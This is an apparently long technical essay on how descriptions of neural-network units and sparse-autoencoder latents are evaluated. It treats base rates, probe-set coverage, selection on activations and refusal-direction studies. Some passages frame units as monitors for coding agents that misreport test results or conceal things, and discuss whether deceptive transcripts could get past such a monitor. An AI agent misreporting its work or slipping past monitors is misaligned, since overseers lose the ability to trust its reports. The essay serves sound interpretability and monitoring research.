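The unit is the same in every column. With a balanced probe set, which is common because it is convenient, nearly every activation is correct. But if a company used this unit to screen a million conversations a day, and a thousand of them contained the concept, the unit would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. The agreement rate would still look excellent, at 99.0%, but a description predicting that the unit never fires would do almost as well, at 98.9%.

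Recall and AUROC stay constant here, so they are useful for comparing results from probe sets with different base rates. Another solution is to recompute precision at a common base rate, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did to compare how well a network can learn rare and common visual concepts. They set the base rate to 1 in 365 because their classifier had 365 classes.

However, this correction is valid only if *r* and *s* are the same in both populations. In the invented example of a unit that fires on both quotation and concealment, they aren't. If the concept is concealment, recall is 100% in both corpora, but the false-positive rate is 0.3% in the agent transcripts and 20% in the news, where quotation is common. A researcher who measured both rates on the transcripts and corrected only for the rarity of concealment in news would predict a precision of 39%, when the true figure is 1.0%. Recall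 and AUROC can also shift when the kinds of inputs change, although a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect them.

### Which scores penalise a wrong description

Many published methods for evaluating descriptions of a unit share a simple structure, and Oikarinen and colleagues fitted methods from 19 studies into one framework. Each method records the unit's activations on the probe set in one list and where the concept is present in another, then computes a score from the two. Methods differ in the score, the source of the concept labels, the size of the pieces they label (a pixel, a token or a whole input), and the probe set.

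Two sanity checks were devised to compare 18 scores for how well a description fits a unit. The missing labels test deletes half of the concept labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. The extra labels test adds labels at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A correct description should score lower in both tests. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in each test, on real vision and language models and on simulated perfect detectors.

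This table gives results for the real models. It swaps the paper's labels for precision and recall, because the paper treats the description as the prediction and the unit as the truth, the reverse of the convention used here.

| Score | Units whose score fell with half the labels missing | Units whose score fell with labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
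| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Agreement rate | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only the first five passed. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. If a cat unit is described as detecting animals, the description is too broad but still gets perfect precision, because every input that fires the unit shows an animal. "Black cats" is too narrow but gets perfect recall, because the unit fires on all of them.

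AUROC and the agreement rate are poor at detecting that a description is too narrow, because most concepts are rare. For example, a perfect detector of a concept present in 1% of inputs has an AUROC of 1. If half of those inputs lose their labels, they make up only about 0.5% of the supposed negatives, and AUROC falls to 0.9975. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, however rare the concept is. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but the same property makes it nearly useless for this purpose when the concept is rare.

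Correlation also came first when Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each score identifies the right description for units with a known function, such as a classifier's output neurons. Cosine similarity came second, but adding 1 to every activation, which doesn't change what the unit responds to, cut its result on one model from 0.90 to 0.04 in the paper. Correlation is probably the best default, although hidden units may differ from the output neurons in this test.

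Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement. Correlation, IoU and F1 all change with the base rate, so a score means little unless the population is stated. A better score also can't make up for inputs missing from the probe set. The label "quotation" has an IoU of 0.99 on the invented news corpus, although the unit also fires on concealment. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the BERT illusion partly to looking only at top-activating inputs, which amounts to measuring precision alone. This is plausible, since "song titles" might well have scored badly over all the Quora questions. But no score computed on Quora questions could have revealed that the same neuron's top Wikipedia sentences describe dated events.

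### The "all and only" test

Huang and colleagues read a description strictly, to mean that the unit fires on all inputs in a stated set Q that fit the description, and on no others in Q. They applied this reading to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Each description had a score for how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Roughly 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6% of those with descriptions, scored at least 0.8, and the team sampled 300 of them.

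The paper tests whether a neuron fires on all inputs that fit its description by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. It tests whether the neuron fires only on such inputs by searching a large corpus for text that fires it and having GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fits. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their descriptions (which the paper calls precision), and 50% of the inputs that fired them fit (which it calls recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on one mention of Thursday but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

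Among these neurons, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. The narrow range of scores, from 0.8 up, would weaken any correlation, but it also matters that GPT-4's score used only ten text excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including one. The description would almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about "2001", which is half of what it covers.

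The figures of 64% and 50% don't describe any single population, because the list of 20 phrases weights rare and common phrases equally, while the corpus search reflects how often things occur. A neuron that fires only on the most common phrases would have higher recall in ordinary text than in this test. Even so, the results are poor enough to show that these descriptions, supposedly among the best available, are unreliable as "all and only" claims.

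Other tests are far less strict. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a description passes the input-based test if the unit's average activation is higher on texts written to fit the description than on neutral texts. A description would pass even if the unit fired on only 10% of the fitting texts and 5% of the neutral ones, with equal strength in both cases. Passing may be enough to decide which units to study further, but it doesn't support any of the four claims.

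### Choosing the target population

All these scores are averages over some population of inputs, so a claim has to specify which one. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise matching the probe inputs to the training data, and Puri and colleagues give the same advice for language models. This suits claims about what a unit usually does, because training on such inputs shaped the unit, but it is harder to do in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that few image collections have the necessary concept labels, which forces researchers to reuse the same one or two. Modern language models also train in stages, on web text and then on conversations and tasks, so their training data may not be a single distribution.

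A bigger problem is that safety claims often concern rare or new situations. If a kind of text makes up one in 100,000 training documents, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 90% chance of containing none. A larger sample would solve this, but no sample of the training data can separate concepts that always occur together in it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine article "el". In its training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor, so "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias. If it detects maleness, the model is only expressing a gender that the text has already given. Sentences about female doctors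 and male bakers would distinguish these readings, but a probe set that matched the training data would contain neither.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that an explanation is usable only for images from the same distribution as the probe set. If that is right, following their advice gives a description that covers inputs like the training data and leaves unusual ones untested. It makes sense to start with the probe set they recommend and then add inputs from the situations the claim is about.

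For a monitor that will run on a deployed model, the natural target population is the deployment traffic, because that traffic determines how many alarms are false. Traffic changes as people find new uses for the model, so a claim about the monitor needs to state the dates of the traffic it covers and be retested over time. Privacy rules may also keep researchers from reading the traffic.

Restricting the claim to one domain, such as English customer-support chats, makes it much easier to test, but nobody should then use the label outside that domain without further evidence.

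A single counterexample refutes a worst-case claim, such as "no deceptive transcript gets past this unit", however well the unit performs on average. Success on 10,000 random transcripts gives little assurance if a model or a user is searching for an exception. The appropriate probe set therefore comes from a deliberate search for failures. If that search finds none, the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough it was.

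A testable claim for a deception monitor might state that, in English transcripts of coding agents from late 2026, the unit's activation exceeds 2.0 on at least 90% of transcripts in which the agent misreports its test results and on at most 1% of the others. It might add that about one transcript in 1,000 contains such a misreport. Readers can then calculate that only about 8% of alarms will be correct if the unit just meets both limits. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that covers the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the model that writes the descriptions and a measure of stability. The checklist would benefit from a line for the target population, because the corpus is only the sampling frame.

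### Whether any answer is free of a distribution

The network's weights fix f(x) for every possible input, so printing them would say exactly what a unit computes, regardless of which inputs anyone chose to test. But nobody could read that answer. A description is useful because it is much shorter, but making it that short usually means getting some inputs wrong.

Once a description has errors, a distribution is unavoidable. Let E be the set of inputs on which the description is wrong about whether the unit fires. Its agreement rate under a distribution P is

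$$1 - P(E)$$

If E is empty, the agreement rate is 1 for every distribution P. If E contains even one input, the rate is 0 for a P that puts all its weight on that input. So a description of when a unit fires holds for every P only if it has no exceptions, which amounts to passing Huang and colleagues' "all and only" test with every possible input in Q. Treating all strings of text as equally likely would not be neutral, because almost all of them are gibberish.

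A researcher can avoid estimating how common each input is by making an exact claim about a limited set of inputs, such as "Among four-digit numbers, the unit fires on 2000 to 2003 and no others." There are only 9,000 four-digit numbers, so the researcher can check them all. This works only if each number appears alone or in a fixed sentence, since the surrounding words can change the activation.

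The translation neuron shows that the original question has two meanings. Anyone with access to the model can check what the neuron does with a sentence about a female doctor. Whether it learned "doctor" or "male" during training may have no answer, because the training data never distinguished them. Lee and colleagues want interpretations to hold outside the training distribution as well as within it. This is sensible, but there are many such distributions, and a researcher still has to say which of them the claim covers.

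## Inputs the probe set leaves out

The frame usually misses part of the target population. A corpus from 2020 contains no transcripts of coding agents from 2026, and a web crawler that keeps only English pages drops Serbian ones. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* also includes the opposite faults, where a frame lists things outside the target population or lists the same thing twice. These are easier to fix than omissions, because a researcher can delete surplus inputs but can't tell from the results that inputs are missing.

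### How large the error can be

Chen, Li and Wu (2024), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, give a short formula for the damage. Let μ₀ be the average score on the inputs the frame covers, μ₁ the average on those it omits, and W₁ the omitted share of the target population. The true average μ is a mixture of the two:

$$\mu = (1-W_1)\,\mu_0 + W_1\,\mu_1$$

The probe set estimates μ₀, so its bias is

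$$\mu_0 - \mu = W_1\,(\mu_0 - \mu_1)$$

The bias is the omitted share of inputs times the difference between the average scores of covered and omitted inputs. It is zero if the frame omits nothing or if both groups have the same average score.

Suppose a description has an agreement rate of 0.95 on the 90% of the target population that the probe set covers and 0.55 on the 10% it omits. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91, so the probe set overstates it by 0.04, which may not matter much. But anyone who relies on the description in the omitted domain will expect 0.95 and get 0.55, an error of 0.40. The error in the omitted domain is always 1/W₁ times the error in the average, where W₁ is the omitted domain's share of the target population, so the same failure changes the average less when the domain is rarer.

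The formula applies to averages, and the omitted share must be calculated over the same inputs as the score, which are all inputs for the agreement rate but only those that fire the unit for precision. In the invented example of a unit that fires on both quotation and concealment, the label "quotation" fits 99.0% of the active news passages and 5.7% of the active agent transcripts. If the target is an equal mixture and the frame contains only news, the frame omits half of all passages but only 21% of the active ones (530 of 2,550). The bias in precision is therefore 0.208 × (0.990 − 0.057), or 0.19, and the true precision is 80%.

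Usually nobody knows μ₁. If the omitted inputs could have any agreement rate from 0 to 1, the true rate in the first example could be anywhere from 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to 0.855 + 0.1 = 0.955. This range is as wide as the omitted share, and collecting more inputs from the same frame doesn't narrow it.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) treats people who don't answer election polls in the same way. A poll is uninformative about their preferences, whatever its size. The paper proposes replacing the usual margin of error with one that allows for the missing group:

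$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{(1-W_1)^2}{N} + W_1^2}$$

Here N is the number of respondents. The formula gives the largest root-mean-square error for a pollster who fills in the missing answers with the middle of the possible range. If 10% of the population is missing, this error is 0.052 for 1,000 respondents and 0.050 for a million.

These bounds can be too wide to be useful. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%, which makes the range at least 98 percentage points wide. Pollsters avoid this by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those who do. The paper argues that this assumption is not credible and that it is better to limit how far apart the two groups can be. One could assume, for example, that agreement on the omitted inputs is no higher than on the covered ones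 and at most 0.20 lower. The range then shrinks to between 0.93 and 0.95, but it excludes the true rate of 0.91 because the assumption is false in this case.

Interpretability researchers can often sample the omitted domain directly. Suppose they obtain 100 random inputs from the omitted domain and the description is right about 55 of them. The uncertainty about that domain is then roughly ±0.10, which contributes only ±0.01 to the overall rate. A hundred inputs from the right place do more here than a million from the old frame. (Combining the two samples requires weighting.)

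Only some omissions need this treatment. Chen and colleagues distinguish stochastic undercoverage, in which every member of the population had some chance of entering the sampling frame, from deterministic undercoverage, in which some members had none. Shoppers at a local mall may be an acceptable frame for a survey of local consumers if most of those consumers might have gone there that month. People without internet access, however, have no chance of being included in an online survey. A corpus that lost a random tenth of its files has stochastic undercoverage, which is harmless provided the files were not sorted by topic. A language filter causes harmful, deterministic undercoverage that weighting cannot repair.

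### Why a larger corpus does not help

The teaching text *Total Survey Error framework* points out that coverage error remains even when everyone in the frame is surveyed. Its example is a firm's outdated staff list, which omits two new employees and includes two former ones. Average earnings are 1,515 on the list and 1,475 among the actual staff, so surveying everyone on the list overestimates the average by 40.

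Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an identity that shows how size and bias interact. Take a population of N members, each with a value G, such as 1 if a description is right about that input and 0 if it is wrong. Let R be 1 for members in the sample and 0 for the rest, and let f = n/N be the sampled share. The sample average is the population average of RG divided by the population average of R, so its error is Cov(R, G)/f. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

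$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

The first term, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures whether members with high values are more likely to be in the sample. The second measures how much of the population is missing, and falls to zero when the sample includes everyone. The third is the standard deviation of G, which reflects how hard the problem is. If every member had the same value, sampling one member would be enough. The identity holds exactly for any method of choosing the sample.

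A larger f would reduce the error if the correlation stayed the same, but when the frame has a gap, the correlation changes with f. The table applies the identity to the earlier example, for probe sets drawn at random from the covered 90% of the target population.

| Probe set as a share of the target population | Correlation ρ | √((1−f)/f) | σ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 9.95 | 0.286 | 0.04 |
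| 10% | 0.047 | 3.00 | 0.286 | 0.04 |
| 90% (the whole frame) | 0.419 | 0.33 | 0.286 | 0.04 |

As the probe set grows, the correlation rises exactly as fast as the middle term falls, so their product stays the same. Even probing every input in the frame gives an estimate of the agreement rate no better than one from about 51 inputs drawn at random from the target population.

The correlations in the table also show how hard it is to judge whether a defect is small. Meng estimates from a large survey of the 2016 US election that the correlation between answering and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation near 1/√N, or about 0.00008 for the 140 million people who voted. A language model can have far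 more possible inputs than that. If a researcher drew 10,000 probe inputs from a frame that covers 90% of a trillion inputs, a correlation of 0.000014 would produce the same error of 0.04.

The sample alone is not enough to estimate this correlation, because R is 1 for every member. As n grows, the usual confidence interval shrinks around the wrong value, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

US vaccine surveys in 2021 provided a rare chance to measure the effect, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled official counts of people who had received a first dose. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys of adults with those counts.

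| Survey | Typical size | Frame | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Addresses with a known phone number or email, about 81% of the Census Bureau's list | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for members who had none | 4.2 points |

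The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence interval contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey estimated national uptake no more accurately than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have.

Gaps in the frames explain only part of these errors. When Bradley and colleagues removed the 21 panel members without their own internet access from one Axios-Ipsos wave, its estimate rose by just 0.5 points. People without a college degree were less likely to answer the Facebook survey and to have been vaccinated. The Census survey corrected for education and race but still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Meng's correlation combines everything that can go wrong between the population and the final data. A text corpus also passes through several stages of selection, such as crawling, filtering and picking the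 first few thousand documents, and a bias at any one of them can be enough to skew the sample.

A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either. Two of three other small-to-medium surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found that 29 differed from them by a statistically significant amount, with 24 of those overestimating the rate. In India, *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the Facebook-based survey less accurate than a smaller, designed one.

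Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the US Facebook survey, object to some of this in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to detect trends and compare places, which a constant bias doesn't prevent. They also point out that Meng's identity covers only the estimation of an average, and that the correlation becomes hard to interpret when people misreport their status. On 27 March 2021, near the survey's worst date for ranking states by vaccination rate, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them equally well, which is a fair correction to the figure of ten. But Bradley and colleagues show that the bias was not constant, and that the survey also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

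A probe set with gaps might still be good enough for ranking units if the missing inputs would change all their scores by about the same amount. That seems doubtful for units that respond to different things. For example, leaving chat out of the probe set will affect the scores of a unit for legal language and a unit for slang by different amounts.

### When the sample decides which units exist

A network's neurons exist regardless of what text a researcher runs through it, but an SAE learns its latents from a training corpus, so a gap in that corpus can mean there is no latent to describe. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE is more likely to have a latent for a concept that is common in its training data. A broader probe set can't fix this, because it can only test the latents the SAE has.

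In a 2024 experiment on refusal, researchers trained two SAEs on activations from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and used the same settings and number of tokens, 400 million. The text for one came from The Pile, and the text for the other came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and language models. The researchers then computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and tried to reconstruct it from as few latents as possible. A single latent from the LMSYS-Chat-1M SAE reconstructed the direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE.

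The chat SAE's most important latent for refusal fired at the end of harmful requests. Its counterpart in the web-text SAE often fired at the end of an assistant's reply, with no clear link to harm. The researchers suspect that harmful text is common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so an SAE with limited capacity learns a broader feature, such as references to harm. They trained only one SAE per corpus on one small model, but another comparison supports their explanation. An SAE trained on chat text with activations from the base model (the version before training as an assistant) reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with activations from the chat model.

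Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, report a milder difference. They took SAEs that Google had trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and continued training some of them on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The original version rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and the chat-trained version reached 0.98. Squaring the cosines shows that the part of the rebuilt direction perpendicular to the true one fell from 26% of its squared length to 4%. This is a substantial improvement, though Yeo and colleagues describe it as slightly higher fidelity.

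The two results are compatible, because the experiments measured different things. Yeo and colleagues let the SAE use every active latent. An SAE can rebuild a direction fairly well this way and still spread it over dozens of latents, none of which anyone would label "refusal". A result of 0.86 may be good enough for rebuilding the model's activations, but the number of latents matters more to someone looking for a single unit to monitor.

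Poor coverage is only one reason an SAE might lack a clean latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues list the geometry of the representation, the limit on how many latents can be active, and encoder errors as separate causes. They advise holding the others fixed when testing one. The Qwen experiment comes close to this, since it kept the model, width, settings and number of tokens the same.

A narrow set of inputs can lead a researcher to overlook a suitable latent and pick another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 for latents that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. The best latents classified about 80% of new SQuAD questions correctly, compared with about 90% for linear classifiers trained on the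 activations.

Outside SQuAD, several of the latents did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if a variable has no value, but poorly on yes/no questions about a passage. The linear classifier did poorly on questions about the ages of celebrities, some of whom were not real, although a few latents did reasonably well. In an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for the equations, the celebrities and the yes/no questions, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. Combining several of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other kinds of question.

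A researcher who had only the SQuAD results might have labeled the best latent "answerability" and reported 80% accuracy. That label is too broad if no single latent covers all these types of question, and if one does, the search failed to find it. A reasonable next step would be to search on a mixture of question types, although the mixture would still leave some types out.

Further training of the network can also make a label out of date. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions, where they still worked fairly well. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share of the variation in activations by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, probably because their base versions had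 already been trained on many conversations.

Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through each base model and its chat version, and selected the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, typically 13–17% of them. Of the latents active in either model on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They applied the same SAE to both models, so each latent stood for the same direction in both, but it fired on different inputs. They call this feature drift.

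For refusal in Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions, once using the base model and once using the chat model. Only five latents were on both lists. The latents picked using the chat model reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for those picked using the base model. Both are far below the 0.86 from Yeo and colleagues, who used a different SAE and did not limit it to 64 latents. Some of the difference between the lists may come from prompt format, because the chat model received its usual conversation markers and the base model a plain line break. Even so, a researcher who had labeled the latents using the base model would have overlooked most of those that matter for refusal in the chat model. It is safer to recheck labels after every round of fine-tuning, using the new model's activations.

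### Checks for missing coverage

Several checks can reveal a gap in the probe set before anyone relies on a unit's label. Most of them require a sample from the target population, but the sample doesn't need concept labels.

One way to find inputs the probe set leaves out is to train a classifier to tell probe inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than chance on new examples, it has found no difference. If it does better, the target inputs it most confidently identifies as target inputs show what the probe set is missing. A classifier would have been able to tell apart the corpora in the BERT experiment.

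This check is weak when the probe set omits only a small share of the target population. Suppose it omits 10% and matches the rest perfectly. Even an ideal classifier can identify only the omitted 10% and does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the omitted share is 1%, the AUROC is 0.505, which is easy to mistake for chance. A classifier can also reach an AUROC near 1 by using page headers or punctuation that have no effect on the unit. A high score is therefore a reason to test the unit on the missing inputs, but it doesn't show that the unit behaves differently on them.

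Such a classifier also can't detect changes in what the concept labels mean. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from semantic shift, a change in which labels go with a given input. An agent's report that "all tests pass" may be honest in one collection and false in another, depending on what happened when the tests ran. If the collections contain only the reports, no classifier can separate the two cases because their texts are identical.

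A more local check measures the distance from each target input to its nearest probe input. The researcher converts every input into a list of numbers, using an embedding model or the network's own activations, and reads the target inputs furthest from anything in the probe set. This can find a small isolated group that barely changes a classifier's overall score. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, explain why such groups matter. In a standard SAE, a latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary in activation space. It can match a concept perfectly on the tested inputs and still fire across large regions that contain no tested inputs. A description based on the tested inputs would not reveal false alarms in those regions.

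However, distance is only as informative as the embedding. Two agent reports that differ by the word "not" may be close neighbours even if only one of them is a lie. *Less is Enough* (2026) examines a related shortcut, which clusters inputs by their embeddings and counts a feature as covered if its cluster appears in the data. It proves that this can count missing features as covered, and recommends counting SAE latents instead. One could list the latents that fire on the target sample but never on the probe set. But the proof defines coverage in terms of SAE latents, so it can't show that they are a reliable guide. If the SAE never learned a latent for a concept, the list will omit that concept.

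Another check for SAEs is to compare reconstruction error across domains. In the Qwen experiment, the web-text SAE explained 81% of the variation in activations on web text and 75% on chat, so the drop did point to the right gap. But it gave little idea of the consequences for refusal, because a concept present in only a few tokens hardly affects an average over all of them. The check can also miss feature drift altogether. Galichin and colleagues found only a small loss in reconstruction for chat models, although largely different latents were active on many tokens.

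The choice of error measure can also hide a difference. Yeo and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. On the model's own replies to harmless instructions, the original SAEs recovered 98–99% of the performance lost when the layer's output is set to zero, and the chat-trained ones recovered about 100%, so the two seem nearly equal by this measure. But the original SAEs raised the prediction loss by 0.13 to 0.18 above its normal level of 0.30, while the chat-trained ones raised it by only 0.02 to 0.04. On harmful prompts, the original SAEs made predictions slightly better than the unmodified model's in every layer tested, so better predictions don't imply more accurate reconstruction. It is therefore worth reporting the reconstruction error alongside any prediction score.

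The most direct check is to score the description separately for each stratum, including each language, as in Karne's comparison of languages and scripts. These scores are what the coverage formula needs, so they show both where a gap is and how much it matters.

A description can look more accurate than it is when a stratum has few inputs. If it makes no mistakes on 30 inputs, its true error rate in that stratum could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. A stratum can also leave out inputs it should cover, as when "Serbian" includes only Serbian in Latin script. Researchers can also test only the strata they think of. The Census survey matched the population on education and race after weighting, and its remaining error came from something it had not accounted for. Bradley and colleagues suspected political partisanship, which the survey was not allowed to ask about.

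A system that is not yet in use may have no sample of the target population to compare with the probe set. Past traffic from similar systems is probably the best substitute, and the bounds can then show how much the result depends on inputs nobody has seen. If a team expects up to 5% of next year's traffic to be of new kinds, and the agreement rate on the known kinds is 95%, the overall rate could be as low as about 90%, because agreement on the new kinds could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

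## Choosing inputs by how strongly they activate the unit

Researchers often label a unit by reading only the few inputs that activated it most, and those inputs can be very different from the rest of the probe set. The label can therefore be misleading even when the probe set covers the whole target population.

Choosing inputs by how strongly they activate a unit is what statisticians call selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases by the value of the thing one wants to explain. Here, the outcome is the unit's activation. Similarly, a writer who studies only the most profitable companies may find that they all had bold founders. That doesn't show that boldness brings profit, because the bankrupt companies may have had bold founders too.

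### What the top inputs hide

Suppose a researcher runs a million sentences through a network and records the activations of one invented unit.

| Kind of sentence | Number | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Bluntly worded blackmail | 200 | 8 to 10 |
| Bluntly worded payment reminders | 3,000 | 2 to 4 |
| Politely worded blackmail | 300 | 0 |
| Everything else | 996,500 | 0 |

The top 20 sentences are all blackmail, so the unit gets the label "blackmail". But 94% of the sentences that activate it are payment reminders, and 60% of the blackmail sentences don't activate it. A larger corpus would make the top 20 even less typical. In 100 million sentences from the same source, the top 20 would be the most extreme 0.1% of the blunt blackmail, and might share another trait, such as a mention of photographs.

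Inputs that activate a unit, whether strongly or weakly, can't reveal the inputs it misses, such as the polite blackmail. Tian and colleagues looked for such misses and found eight latents that scored above 0.9 for interpretability but fired on none of the new passages written to resemble the latents' examples. For three of the eight, the problem may lie in the passages, because they opened with the text that was supposed to activate the latent.

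### How much of a neuron's effect the top inputs explain

Moderate activations would matter little if they had no effect on what the network does. To test this, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, took a ResNet-50 image classifier and removed its neurons one at a time, by setting their activations to zero. They define a neuron's impact on an image as the average of its effects on accuracy and on loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. For neuron *k* and image *x*,

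$$I_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{C(x) - C_{-k}(x)}{\sum_j C(x_j)} + \frac{L_{-k}(x) - L(x)}{\sum_j L(x_j)}\right)$$

Here C(x) is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise, L(x) is the loss, and the subscript −k marks the network without the neuron. Impact is positive when the neuron helps. The top images' share is the sum of the absolute impacts on those images divided by the same sum over all 50,000 validation images.

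| Most activating images | Share of all images | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

MILAN, an earlier labelling method, describes a neuron from its top 15 images, which account for 0.258% of the neuron's total impact on average. One version of CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, which account for 1.522%. Each top-15 image has between eight and nine times the impact of an average image, but there are too few of them to make up much of the total.

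These percentages probably understate the importance of the top images somewhat. Many neurons in such a network are rarely at zero, so setting one to zero disturbs the network even on images where the neuron was at its usual level. Taking absolute values also makes small increases and decreases in loss add up over thousands of images instead of cancelling. Using each neuron's average activation as the baseline instead of zero might give the top images a larger share, but that share would have to be much larger to justify ignoring the other 49,900 images.

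Moderate activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. Neuron 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower activations it responds mainly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top images miss the dogs. The top images are less misleading for neuron 140, which responds to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

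Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which they fit to its activations on all images in a training portion of the probe set. On held-out images, the better version of this method predicts activations with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. Part of the gain must come from length, because these descriptions contain up to ten concepts, while the older ones contain a single phrase. Even the new descriptions leave most of the neuron's role unexplained. When the researchers replaced its real activations with the predicted ones, the result scored 0.07 on a scale where always predicting the average activation scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

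### Random samples and activation bands

The simplest alternative is a random sample of all inputs, but this is wasteful for a unit that rarely fires. A thousand random sentences from the invented corpus would contain about three that activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, avoid this with importance sampling, which picks informative inputs more often and corrects for this with weights. A researcher writing a description can instead sample at random from only the active inputs. Twenty active sentences would then contain one or two cases of blackmail on average, but there is a 27% chance they would contain none.

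Researchers can also divide the active inputs into bands by activation and take equal numbers from each. The results depend on how they draw the bands. Most papers use quantiles, so that every band holds the same number of inputs. This guarantees a spread of strengths but doesn't make rare, strong activations more common in the sample. For example, the top quarter of the 3,200 active sentences contains all 200 cases of blackmail and 600 reminders. If a researcher takes five sentences from each quarter, the expected number of blackmail cases is 1.25, the same as in a random sample of 20, and the chance of getting none is 24%.

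Sampling from activation bands of equal width shows both meanings. With boundaries at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, the top band contains only blackmail, and taking five sentences from each occupied band gives five cases of blackmail and ten reminders. But the sample no longer shows how common each meaning is, so any score computed on it needs weights.

### Hard negatives and separate test sets

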